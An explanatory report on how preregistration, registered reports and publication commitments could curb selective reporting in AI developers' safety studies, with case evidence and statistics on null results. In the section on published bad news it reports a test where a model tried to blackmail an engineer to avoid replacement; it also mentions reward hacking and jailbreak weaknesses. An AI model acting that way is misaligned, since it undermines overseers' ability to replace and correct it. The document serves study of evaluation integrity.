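# Preregistration and commitments to publish null results in AI developers' safety studies

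## What is registered, what is promised, and what a null result means

Preregistration means depositing a dated record of a study's hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before collecting the data. A publication commitment is a promise to publish a study's results whatever they are, made before anyone knows them. Both practices come from fields such as medicine and psychology, where researchers wanted to curb selective reporting, which is choosing which studies, outcomes or analyses to publish based on what they showed. Selective reporting is tempting when the party running a study stands to gain or lose from its result. Companies that build large AI models are in that position, since they run most of the safety studies of their own models and decide what to publish.

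AI developers publish most of their safety studies in system cards, which report tests of a model and usually appear at its release. OpenAI introduced its July 2026 card for the GPT-5.6 models as a detailed report of its work to understand and mitigate their safety risks. Carro, Burnell and colleagues looked at recent cards from some of the largest developers in *PREP-Eval*, a proposed protocol for planning and registering AI evaluations. They found very little about why a developer had chosen the tests it reported, or whether it had run others and left them out, so a reader cannot tell from the card whether a company hid a result. Preregistration would help, but it is "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", according to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026).

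### What developers study

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the usual formats: question sets with automatic grading, tasks that give the model software tools and a goal, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer, and red teaming, in which experts probe the model by hand. In an uplift study, some people do a task with the model's help, others do it with ordinary tools such as internet search, and researchers compare their performance.

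Tests of safeguards measure how well refusals, filters and monitoring withstand deliberate attempts to get round them. Tests of behaviour measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) covered honesty, reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) and the model's awareness of being evaluated. Other studies measure effects on users, such as whether a chatbot shifts people's beliefs or makes them emotionally reliant on it.

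Studies with human participants are hard to repeat because researchers have to recruit and pay the participants and get approval from an ethics board. A study that involves only a model doesn't have these obstacles. Vaccaro (2026) writes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that one more run takes seconds and costs pennies, and that discarded runs leave no visible trace in the published work.

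### One study, from question to system card

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI replaced the default models in ChatGPT. The accompanying card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports a self-harm test in which simulated users held long, deliberately difficult conversations with the model. OpenAI computed the share of the model's messages that complied with its safety policy. The June version of the outgoing model had scored 0.967, and the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.901, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI published this result, so the example is not an accusation, but the card contains enough numbers to show how easily the same work could have supported a different account.

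A company chooses its research question, including which harms to test and what to compare the new model with. OpenAI compared Sol with the June version of its predecessor. Sol would have looked like an improvement over the May version, which had scored 0.852 on the same test. A company can also choose not to test for a harm, in which case it has no result to withhold.

Researchers next do pilot runs, small trials to debug their prompts and scoring, which show them results before the study officially begins. Vaccaro gives the example of a researcher who tries fifteen wordings of a prompt before settling on one. This is often legitimate design work, but the researcher may have chosen that wording because it produced the expected pattern.

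The researchers then fix a specification, meaning one complete set of choices of model version, prompts, settings, scoring rule and analysis. OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which it says covers the vast majority of use, and its capability tests at the highest, to find the upper bound. Those choices are sensible and OpenAI disclosed them, but a less careful developer could make the opposite ones without saying so. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer could get a reassuringly low score just by making little effort, because better prompts, extra training and added software tools can all raise a model's performance.

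Analysis leaves more room for discretion. OpenAI also ran a standard self-harm benchmark, which scores only the model's final response, and the two models scored about the same, at 0.937 and 0.934. If OpenAI had published only that benchmark, the card would have shown no change on self-harm in adult conversations. If a plan had named the long-conversation test as the main outcome, reporting the benchmark instead would be outcome switching, which means reporting a different main outcome from the one in the plan. OpenAI published both results and added that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments. The online data may be the better guide, but without a dated plan, nobody outside OpenAI can know which measurement it had meant to rely on if they disagreed.

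Results then go through internal review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model advances to each new stage, with possible scrutiny by an internal advisory group and oversight by a board committee. The commentator thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that at Anthropic, a dedicated team's evaluations go to internal critics, then to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the chief executive decides. Such reviewers can catch a bad study, but they see the results while the company can still drop or reword them, and some of them are responsible for the launch.

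The company may also change the model and test again, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 in November 2026. In a passage thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals), and that it then adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Finding and fixing such problems is the purpose of testing. OpenAI disclosed both the drop in resistance and the fix. A card with only the final scores would have been accurate but much less informative.

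Publication is the last and simplest point at which a study can be lost. If the company leaves the study out of the card and writes no paper about it, outsiders have no reason to suspect it exists.

### What each device can reach

In the usual form of preregistration, as Carro and colleagues describe it, researchers upload their plan to a time-stamped repository and can keep it hidden until they choose to open it. They may depart from the plan if they do so visibly. Readers can then separate confirmatory analysis, which the researchers fixed before seeing the data, from exploratory analysis, which they chose afterwards. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018), in *The preregistration revolution*, describe the underlying distinction as prediction versus postdiction, and argue that mistaking one for the other makes findings less credible.

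*Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* sets a stricter standard, requiring that the repository be discoverable and that researchers report every analysis they planned. This stricter standard is the one that matters for company research, because outsiders can't check a study against a plan that is never made public. If the plan is public, they can see that the published study differs from it or that no study ever appeared, though they still won't have the missing results.

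Preregistration is weakest on pilot runs. Vaccaro concedes that a researcher could try many versions of a study and register only the one that worked. She proposes requiring the plan to disclose the pilot history. A dishonest researcher could still falsify that history, but the false account would be on record. Carro and colleagues would add outside feedback on the plan. This makes it awkward to register a study that has already finished, because a reviewer may ask for changes that the researcher can no longer make.

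A registered report builds that feedback in. A journal reviews the study's plan, accepts the paper before results exist, and publishes it whatever the results are. *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report* (Henderson and Chambers, 2022) describes two stages. Authors first submit their question, methods and analysis plan. If reviewers are satisfied, the journal grants "in-principle acceptance", and the authors collect their data and submit a full manuscript. Reviewers then check only whether the authors kept to the plan and whether the conclusions follow from the results. *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* points out that reviewers can spot departures more easily than under plain preregistration, because they have seen both the plan and the manuscript.

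The format has two drawbacks for AI developers. First, a round of peer review before data collection would be hard to fit into a short testing schedule. The AI Security Institute, for example, aims to finish its lightest tier of tests within a few days and its standard tier within one to two weeks. Second, in-principle acceptance commits the journal but not the company, so a company that dislikes its results can keep them out of the journal by never submitting the second manuscript.

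A publication commitment can get results released when the other devices cannot, because it binds the party that holds them. On its own, it is easy to evade. A company could technically comply by publishing a study after changing its main outcome. Nobody could check that every promised result had appeared without a list of the studies the company had begun, which preregistration provides.

| Stage | Preregistration | Registered report | Publication commitment |
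|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Dates the question, cannot make a company ask it | Reviewers judge whether it is worth asking | No effect |
| Pilot runs | Helps if the plan discloses them | Reviewers can ask about them | Helps if the promise includes them |
| Specification | Exposes a later change | Reviewers can object before the study runs | No effect |
| Analysis | Exposes outcome switching | Reviewers compare paper and plan | No effect |
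| Internal review | A dropped study leaves an entry without a result | The journal notices if no manuscript arrives | Rules out dropping the study |
| Publication | Shows the gap | Guarantees a place in print | Obliges the company to fill the gap |

### Good nulls and bad nulls

The promise people usually ask for is to "publish null results". A null result shows no detectable effect or difference, so its meaning depends on how small a difference the study could detect. In OpenAI's August card, for example, the new model scored 0.906 on conversations about extremism and the old one 0.943, so the failure rate on these deliberately hard prompts rose from 5.7% to 9.4%. OpenAI called the models comparable because the difference was not statistically significant. All the extremism scores in that table match a whole number out of 53, so the test set may have had only 53 conversations, in which case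 the gap is two conversations. A test of that size would miss a fairly large deterioration.

Whether a company welcomes a null result depends on what the study was looking for. In a hypothetical study, a developer recruits 60 people without laboratory training and asks them to plan a harmless experiment that takes the same skills as making a dangerous pathogen. Half have the model and the internet, and half have only the internet. The two groups average 41 and 39 points out of 100, respectively, with a standard deviation of 20 in each. The difference is 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to +12, and the developer announces that it found no uplift. This is good news for the company, which can release the model and cite the study.

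Now imagine that the same developer has built a filter to stop the model from helping with computer break-ins. Testers get usable help in 46 of 200 attempts with the filter off and 44 of 200 with it on. As before, there is no statistically detectable difference. This result is unfavourable to the company, meaning that the company would prefer it not to be known, because it was counting on the filter to work.

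The company has every reason to publish the uplift study, so the worry is that readers will mistake a weak null for a strong one. The interval includes a gain of 12 points. Henderson and Chambers recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers name the smallest difference that would matter in advance, then test whether the data rule out a difference that large. If the plan had named 5 points, this study would have failed that test. They also recommend checking that the study could have found an effect at all. Here, the developer might give a third group help from an expert and confirm that their scores rise. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) similarly calls for setting the detectable rates and decision criteria for red teaming before deciding on deployment, and for claiming only what the result supports.

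A promise to publish null results would keep the filter study from disappearing, but it would not cover other results a developer might want to withhold. In medicine, a null often means that the drug failed, so the promise covers much of what a drug company would like to hide, though not side effects. Most AI safety studies resemble the search for side effects, because the developer hopes to find no dangerous capability, uplift, deception or harm to users, and a null is the result it wants. A company that promised only to publish nulls would mostly be promising to publish its good news. It could withhold an uplift study in which the model *did* help, and the promise would not cover OpenAI's drop on self-harm either, because that drop was statistically significant.

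A promise to publish has to cover every result. If it covered only unfavourable results, the company would decide, after seeing each result, whether it was unfavourable. Readers also need the favourable results, because one alarming result means something different among three studies than among thirty. *Who needs registered reports?* gives the general reason: if a question is important enough, the answer is important whether it is yes or no. A company can withhold details that would help an attacker while still publishing what it tested and what it found.

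## Evidence that AI developers report their research selectively

Outsiders have no list of every study that any large AI developer has started. Comparing such a list with what the company published would give the best evidence of selective reporting. The available evidence comes from current and former employees' accounts, internal papers that surfaced in lawsuits, the records of one public leaderboard, and the companies' own documents. Some of it concerns research on jobs or social media and bears only indirectly on AI safety studies, but it is still relevant because the same companies decide what to publish about their models.

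### Accounts from inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on the negative effects of AI. WIRED had four sources close to the situation, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). The report centered on Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI's economic research team that September. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other member of the team also left.

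OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, including work on disruptions as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had already answered Cunningham's complaint in an internal message. He wrote that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that a company that deploys AI is also expected to take responsibility for the outcomes. That is a reasonable view for an executive, but it leaves open what happens to a finding that embarrasses the company and has no obvious remedy.

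WIRED also reported that Chatterji, an economist, answers to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, whom Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* calls an expert on damage control. This gives some grounds for concern because Lehane's job is to protect the company's reputation, though Chatterji might still publish everything.

Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies a finished study that OpenAI withheld. Both describe reluctance, and a reluctant company may never start a study that could produce awkward results. Preregistration would not help in that case, because there would be no plan to register.

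Miles Brundage's earlier departure from OpenAI fits the same pattern but has a milder explanation. Brundage, who led policy research there, left in October 2024 and wrote that he was struggling to publish on everything he cared about because OpenAI was so prominent and so many people reviewed its output from different angles. These pressures could make a company cautious about publishing any result, whether good or bad. Fortune (2024) reported that the economic researchers had been part of Brundage's team until he left, when they moved to Chatterji's.

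OpenAI has since published a study on job losses. In April 2026 its economists estimated that 18% of US jobs were at "relatively higher risk" in the near term, though Morningstar notes that they thought even those jobs were more likely to be reorganised or to expand than to be lost. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) also reported the study's finding that workers in the most vulnerable jobs already use AI for three times as many of their relevant tasks as workers in less exposed ones. The study shows that OpenAI doesn't forbid research on the subject, but it does little to settle WIRED's charge, because a company that preferred good news would also be willing to publish a study with a reassuring conclusion.

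OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”* explains how the company's economics team chooses its subjects, which include layoffs. The team says it wants to inform the public without overclaiming, but it does not promise to publish whatever it finds.

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former employees, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

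An embargo that protects trade secrets delays a paper whether its results are good or bad, so it isn't selective reporting in the sense used here. But some of the researchers also said that Google DeepMind had held back work that showed its own models performing worse, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, and that would be selective reporting. They said that it had held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models too, which looks more like a wish to avoid a public fight than an attempt to make its own models look good. Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that it remained committed to research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

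Google DeepMind now adds about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who leaves, down from roughly twelve, according to data from the firm Zeki in Fortune (2026). Zeki's researchers suggest that the publication rules may have made the company less attractive, but their evidence is mainly that the two changes coincided. Of the people who left in the past year, 35% went to Meta or OpenAI, which makes it less likely that freedom to publish was their main concern.

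### Project Mercury

In November 2025, lawyers for US school districts filed a brief that drew on internal documents Meta had to hand over in a lawsuit. Meta develops AI models as well as running Facebook and Instagram. The brief described Project Mercury, a study of what happens to people when they stop using Facebook.

Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study of people who left Facebook for a week. These people reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). School districts allege in the filings that Meta then called off further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. Firstpost quotes a message from the brief in which one employee insisted that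 the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. An employee also asked whether Meta would look like the tobacco companies if it withheld bad results and they leaked.

Meta says it stopped the study because the method had failed. Participants in such a study know they have left Facebook, so those who already think it is bad for them may feel better because they expect to. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that Mercury began with a pilot to test whether the researchers could overcome this problem, and that they could not. LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025) quotes him as saying that the result "doesn't show anything about the actual effect of using the platform".

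Stone's objection is serious, and researchers can't avoid it by giving people a placebo version of Facebook. It would justify Meta in refusing to call the effect causal, but it doesn't explain why Meta kept the result private, since the company could have published the study along with the objection. Stone himself said other public studies had found the same thing.

Both sides agree that Meta ran the study, got an unwelcome result and went no further, but they disagree about why. A dated plan could have helped if it had stated, before the pilot, what result would show that the researchers had overcome the expectation problem. Outsiders could then have checked whether the pilot failed that test or Meta found the flaw after seeing the result. Meta had some experience with such plans from working with outside academics on preregistered studies of the 2020 US election.

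The school districts also allege that Meta misled Congress by saying that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Mercury is weaker support for this allegation because the quoted findings concern people who stopped using Facebook, with no separate result for teenage girls. Reuters, which broke the story, also corrected it by removing a reference to Instagram from the opening claim, according to a notice in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025).

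The documents behind the brief did not become public with it. Meta had asked the court to strike them, and Stone said the company objected only to how much the school districts wanted to unseal. Readers at that time therefore had only the quotations the opposing lawyers chose, which is also selective reporting.

Meta's internal research came up again in August 2026, when a group of states took the company to trial over harm to young users. According to NPR's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026), Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, told the jury that the states had taken the company's studies out of context. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, testified that internal research showed young users having harmful experiences at rates well above what Meta disclosed. The parties proposed a $17 billion settlement in the trial's second week, so the jury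 never weighed his testimony against Meta's denial. The main terms listed in Mondaq's *META Settles Multi-state Child Safety And Privacy Litigation* include an independent auditor with broad access to company information and a ban on misleading statements about safety features, but no requirement to publish internal research.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that research on technology has a built-in conflict of interest because companies that might face regulation produce and control the data scientists need. A lawsuit can force disclosure, but this took about five years in Mercury's case and happens only when someone sues the company.

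### Private tests on a public leaderboard

For AI models themselves, the best count of unreported attempts comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses the gap between two models' scores to estimate how often one should beat the other. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

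*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several models in private and publish only their preferred model's score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

Publishing only the best score is misleading because each score is partly luck. If a company enters ten equally good models, some will happen to get friendlier voters, and the top score will overstate how good any of them is. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so a 100-point gain implies that the variants' scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points.

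How much of the gain is real depends on what causes that spread. The site's operators replied that variants differ in quality, and that a company which builds several and releases the best has released a better model. They also said that since March 2024 they had publicly described the testing of unreleased models, and that it made no sense to list scores for models nobody could use.

The operators are right that choosing the best of several different models is ordinary product development. But Singh and colleagues also entered their own variants on the live site, and found that submitting several could give a company an advantage even when the models were identical. The extra points in that case come from luck, which the operators' argument doesn't cover. The size of this advantage is in dispute.

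In a plainer example, Meta advertised a high score for a Llama 4 model, but the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. Meta's announcement labeled the score as experimental. The operators of the site that scored the model said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules.

Chatbot Arena measures which answers users prefer, so this evidence doesn't show that a company picked its best safety score. But a company could report safety tests just as selectively, and it would be much harder to catch. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's 27 variants because Meta tested them on a website run by someone else. A developer that runs its own refusal test holds the only record of how many versions it tried.

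### Gaps in the companies' documents

Carro and colleagues found that system cards contain little information about how developers chose their tests, and some models are released without a card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one and told the news site TechCrunch that the model did not need a separate card because it was not a frontier model. Google described its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, in March 2025, as experimental and published a card about three weeks later. Because the companies themselves decide which releases count as frontier or finished, they also decide which ones need a safety report.

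The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose overall. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers also changed some of their questions and added new companies, which may account for part of the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

A low score on the index is evidence of secrecy, not selective reporting. A company that published nothing about its tests would score badly without having selected anything, while one that published hundreds of pages of favourable results could score well. The index found companies most secretive about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models after release. Usage matters most here, because if a chatbot is harming its users, the company would probably see it first in usage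 data.

### The bad news that developers do publish

Developers also publish results that make them look bad. The drop on self-harm in OpenAI's August 2026 card is one example. In April 2025 the company reported that its o3 model gave false answers to 33% of a set of questions about people, compared with 16% for the older o1. A month later Anthropic reported a test that gave Claude Opus 4 information that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs, even when its replacement supposedly shared its values. In the same system card, Anthropic disclosed that an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, had advised against releasing an early version of the model.

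Google DeepMind published a negative result days before the Financial Times reported on its publication rules. Its researchers had spent much effort on sparse autoencoders, tools that break down a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. They tested whether the tools helped detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, a much simpler method, worked better, especially on kinds of requests that weren't in the detectors' training data. The team reported this in a public post and said it would give this line of research lower priority.

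These examples show that AI companies publish some unfavourable results. They are weaker evidence that companies publish all of them, because some unfavourable results do the company little harm. The sparse autoencoder result hurt a research programme but not Google's products. Users of o3 would have noticed the false answers anyway. Anthropic presents itself as the careful company, and a frightening test result can support that image. The most informative case would be a result that damaged a product, that outsiders were unlikely to discover, and that the company published anyway. OpenAI's self-harm result comes fairly close, since few outsiders could have repeated a test that used the company's own simulated users and scoring.

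### Why nobody can estimate the share withheld

Outsiders can count the studies a company publishes, but they can't calculate the share it withholds because they don't know how many it started.

Suppose two companies have each published 40 safety studies, eight of them unfavourable. The first published every study it started. The second published all 32 of its favourable studies but only a third of its unfavourable ones, so it started 56 studies, 24 of them unfavourable, and withheld 16 (29%). Unfavourable results made up 43% of the second company's studies, but readers see 20% for both companies.

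Leaks don't solve this problem. If three of the 16 missing studies reached the press, readers would know only that the second company had withheld at least three. They would probably also think worse of it than of a company that had withheld 30 studies, none of which leaked. Published bad news doesn't help readers tell the two companies apart either, because both could point to the same eight examples.

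Statisticians can sometimes infer from published studies that others are missing. For example, small studies may report larger effects than big ones because small studies with unremarkable results went unpublished. This method needs many studies of the same effect, along with their sizes and margins of error, but a system card usually reports one company's measurement of one model, on a test that may change before the next release. Outside evaluators could count their own tests, but they see only part of a developer's work, and some have had disputes with developers over what they may publish.

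A list of started studies would supply the missing number if everyone agreed on what counts as a start. A start is harder to define for AI safety tests than for drug trials. A drug trial begins when a doctor enrols a patient, whereas an engineer can quickly run a safety test, change the prompt and run it again. Counting every run would make the list too long to read, but counting only full studies would let a company leave out anything that went badly by calling it a pilot. Meta says that Project Mercury was a pilot, so such a list would not have included it.

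## How unreported choices change what a safety study appears to show

The more often a company repeats a test or reanalyses its data, the more likely it is to get the result it wants by chance. The size of this increase depends on whether the company claims a benefit, such as a working safeguard, or the absence of a harm.

### False positives

Suppose a developer tests a safeguard that does nothing. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. This threshold, written α, is the probability that a single analysis will wrongly find an effect. If the developer tries k independent analyses, the probability that none of them will do so is (1 − α)^k, so the chance of at least one false positive is

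1 − (1 − α)^k

which comes to 23% for five analyses and 64% for 20. In an ordinary two-sided test, half of these errors make the safeguard look harmful. A developer interested only in good news would still have about a 40% chance of finding some in 20 attempts.

If the developer analyses the same data in 20 ways, the analyses aren't independent and their results will tend to agree. The chance of at least one false positive will therefore fall somewhere between 5% and 64%. But Bell and Kampman (2021) point out in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* that false positives become almost certain when researchers search widely enough.

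Readers can correct for multiple analyses if they know how many the developer ran. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by the number of analyses. With the usual threshold of 5%, a developer who ran 20 would need a result that chance would produce less than 0.25% of the time. If the developer reports only one of the 20, readers have no reason to make this correction. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that researchers define in their plan which comparisons the correction will cover.

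### Clean results

Repeating a test can also produce the clean results that developers usually want from safety studies. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of runs and each test consists of 100 runs. A test would find two violations on average, but 13% of tests (0.98^100) would find none. If the developer ran ten independent versions of the test, there would be a 76% chance that at least one found no violations, and the developer could report only that one. If it reported all ten, readers would see about 20 violations in 1,000 runs.

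Developers tend to reuse prompts, so ten versions of a test are rarely independent. If every version gave identical results, the chance of getting at least one clean result from ten versions would stay at 13%. In an intermediate case, all ten versions use the same 100 prompts, half of the violations come from prompts that cause a violation every time, and the other half occur at random. If the set includes one of the prompts that always cause a violation, no version can come out clean. The chance of getting at least one clean result is then 36%.

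| True violation rate | Clean result from one test of 100 runs | Best of ten, half the violations shared | Best of ten, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 4% | 6% |
| 3% | 5% | 20% | 39% |
| 2% | 13% | 36% | 76% |
| 1% | 37% | 61% | 99% |

The versions may also differ in how often they provoke violations. If nine of them have a 2% violation rate and the tenth, which is worded more gently, has a 0.2% rate, the chance of at least one clean result rises to 95%. The clean result will usually come from the tenth version, and it will describe that version fairly but be a poor guide to what happens when users word their requests differently.

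### What zero failures rule out

Even an honestly reported clean result doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If a model breaks a rule with probability p on each run, the probability of seeing no violations in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Drug safety specialists call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how regulators have them use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

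A test of 100 runs with no violations leaves open a violation rate of up to 3%. For AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* puts this upper limit at 0.57%. A model with that rate would comply with 5,700 of every million similar requests. A developer would need about 30,000 runs with no violations to rule out a rate above one in 10,000.

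The rule of three assumes that the published test was the only one. If the developer ran ten independent versions of 100 runs each and published one with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 5% instead of 3%.

It also assumes that the runs are independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model tends to respond to them similarly. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 1,000 prompts provide roughly as much information as 290 independent ones, by the formula in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured Anthropic models on a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping tripled the margin of error.

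Developers can also choose what to count. In its model card for Claude 2, an older model, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but didn't report how many of those were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that matters most to users.

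*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers who read that a drug caused no serious harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. The same question applies to AI tests, however large the sample, because the 3/n limit covers only prompts like the ones in the test. If a developer tests its model only on easy questions, the limit doesn't apply to the model's failure rate on harder ones.

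### When "no difference" counts as evidence

Comparisons between two models or two groups of people can also miss a harm. A study's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size. The hypothetical uplift study described earlier had 30 people in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points. If the model really raised scores by 5 points, the study's power to detect that gain would be only about 16%.

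Studies usually aim for 80% power. This takes about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² people in each group, where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference to be detected. Here that comes to about 250. A study of that size would also have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point gain if the model gave no help.

Tests without human participants are cheaper to enlarge, but many are still too small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* estimates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version has halved a 1% rate of harmful answers. None of the eight test sets it examined had more than 2,100 prompts, and their statistical power ranged from 15% to 59%.

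A claim of no difference also needs an equivalence test, with the smallest difference that matters as its margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives a simple way to run one, which is to check whether the whole 95% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

A difference can fall within a study's registered margin and still be statistically significant. *Safety Under Scaffolding* compared models answering directly with the same models inside scaffolds, which are programs that guide a model through several steps. Its registered margin was 2 percentage points. One scaffold, ReAct, which lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools, lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. This drop was statistically significant but within the margin.

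*PresenceBench* (2026) studied how models adapt to a user's state. Human raters found safety failures in six of 72 responses when the models followed a policy for adapting to the user, compared with one of 72 without it. The difference was not significant, but the confidence interval ran from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points, so the policy could have made the models much less safe. *PresenceBench* does not conclude from these numbers that the policy is harmful or that it is safe. A company that wanted to launch the product could accurately report "no significant difference" and leave out the interval.

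Correcting for multiple comparisons would make that report look even better. The correction in *PresenceBench* raised the p-value, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance, from 0.116 to 0.579. Such corrections reduce false positives, which is appropriate when a company claims a benefit. But the stricter threshold also makes a study more likely to miss a real effect, which is the greater concern when the effect could be a hidden harm.

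An average can also hide large changes that cancel out. *Safety Under Scaffolding* tested sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, with a scaffold called map-reduce that splits a question into parts. The average score rose by 0.4 points, which was not significant. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse with the scaffold, and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better.

Margins work only if researchers set them before seeing the results, because otherwise a company could pick one wide enough to pass. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 16 sources claiming that smaller, compressed versions of models matched the originals, and found that none had declared a numerical margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six cited a figure measured afterwards.

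Pesticide regulators have faced the same problem with studies of honeybees, and *Equivalence testing in pesticide risk assessment* (2026) describes their response. A 2010 guideline asked for only four colonies per site and did not ask for repetition at other sites, so a study could easily miss serious harm. In 2013 the European Food Safety Authority called for studies with an 80% chance of detecting a 7% fall in colony size. Under a stricter approach, regulators accept that the risk is low only if the data rule out a 10% fall. A small, noisy study then counts against the company, so the company has a reason to run a better one.

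### Choices peculiar to language models

Like drug researchers, AI developers can choose among analyses, but they can also do something close to changing the drug, the patients and the measuring instrument in an afternoon, which drug researchers can't easily do. Vaccaro lists dozens of such choices and proposes a registration template that would fix them in advance. Seven matter especially for safety tests: the model version, the prompt, the sampling settings, retries, the effort spent drawing out a capability, the handling of refusals and the automated grader.

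Developers produce many versions of a model during training, so they may test one and release another. Outside researchers can also get a version they didn't request. *Safety Under Scaffolding* had to discard 2,000 answers because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

The prompt includes the question's format as well as its wording. On matched sycophancy questions in the same study, models resisted the user's opinion 34% of the time when choosing between listed answers and 53% when writing their own. GPT-5.2 came first on multiple choice, with 57% against 42% for Opus 4.6, but Opus came first on written answers, with 75% against 60%. Each company could have chosen the format that favoured its model. The two formats were also scored differently, so the gap reflects the whole procedure rather than the format alone.

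Sampling settings control how much randomness goes into a model's answers. At a temperature of zero, the best-known such setting, the model always picks the most likely next word. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly ranges evenly across questions from one in three to certainty. The model scores 67% on average at normal temperature but 75% at zero, although its knowledge hasn't changed. Similarly, a model that chose between complying and refusing in a single step, and complied 30% of the time at normal temperature, would never comply at zero.

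Test software often retries when a model returns an error or an unreadable answer. If a developer also retried violations and counted only those that happened twice, a 2% violation rate would shrink to 0.04%. In real use, retries help the attacker. At that 2% rate, someone who sent the same request 100 times would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

Failing to elicit a dangerous capability is informative only if the testers would probably have succeeded on a model that had it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends checking this on a model already known to have the capability. If the testers' method succeeds 90% of the time on that model and 10% of the time on a safe one, a single failure cuts the odds that the new model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If a low-effort method succeeds only 20% of the time on the dangerous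 model and 10% on the safe one, a failure cuts the odds by just 11%. The paper finds that developers routinely build comparison models but almost never report their testers' success rate on them.

A model's score on a capability test can depend on how the developer counts refusals. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions about dangerous biology and answers 30 of the other 60 correctly. Its score is 30% if refusals count as wrong answers and 50% if the developer leaves them out. The 30% figure may describe the product users get, but the 50% figure is a better guide to what the model could do if someone got past its refusals.

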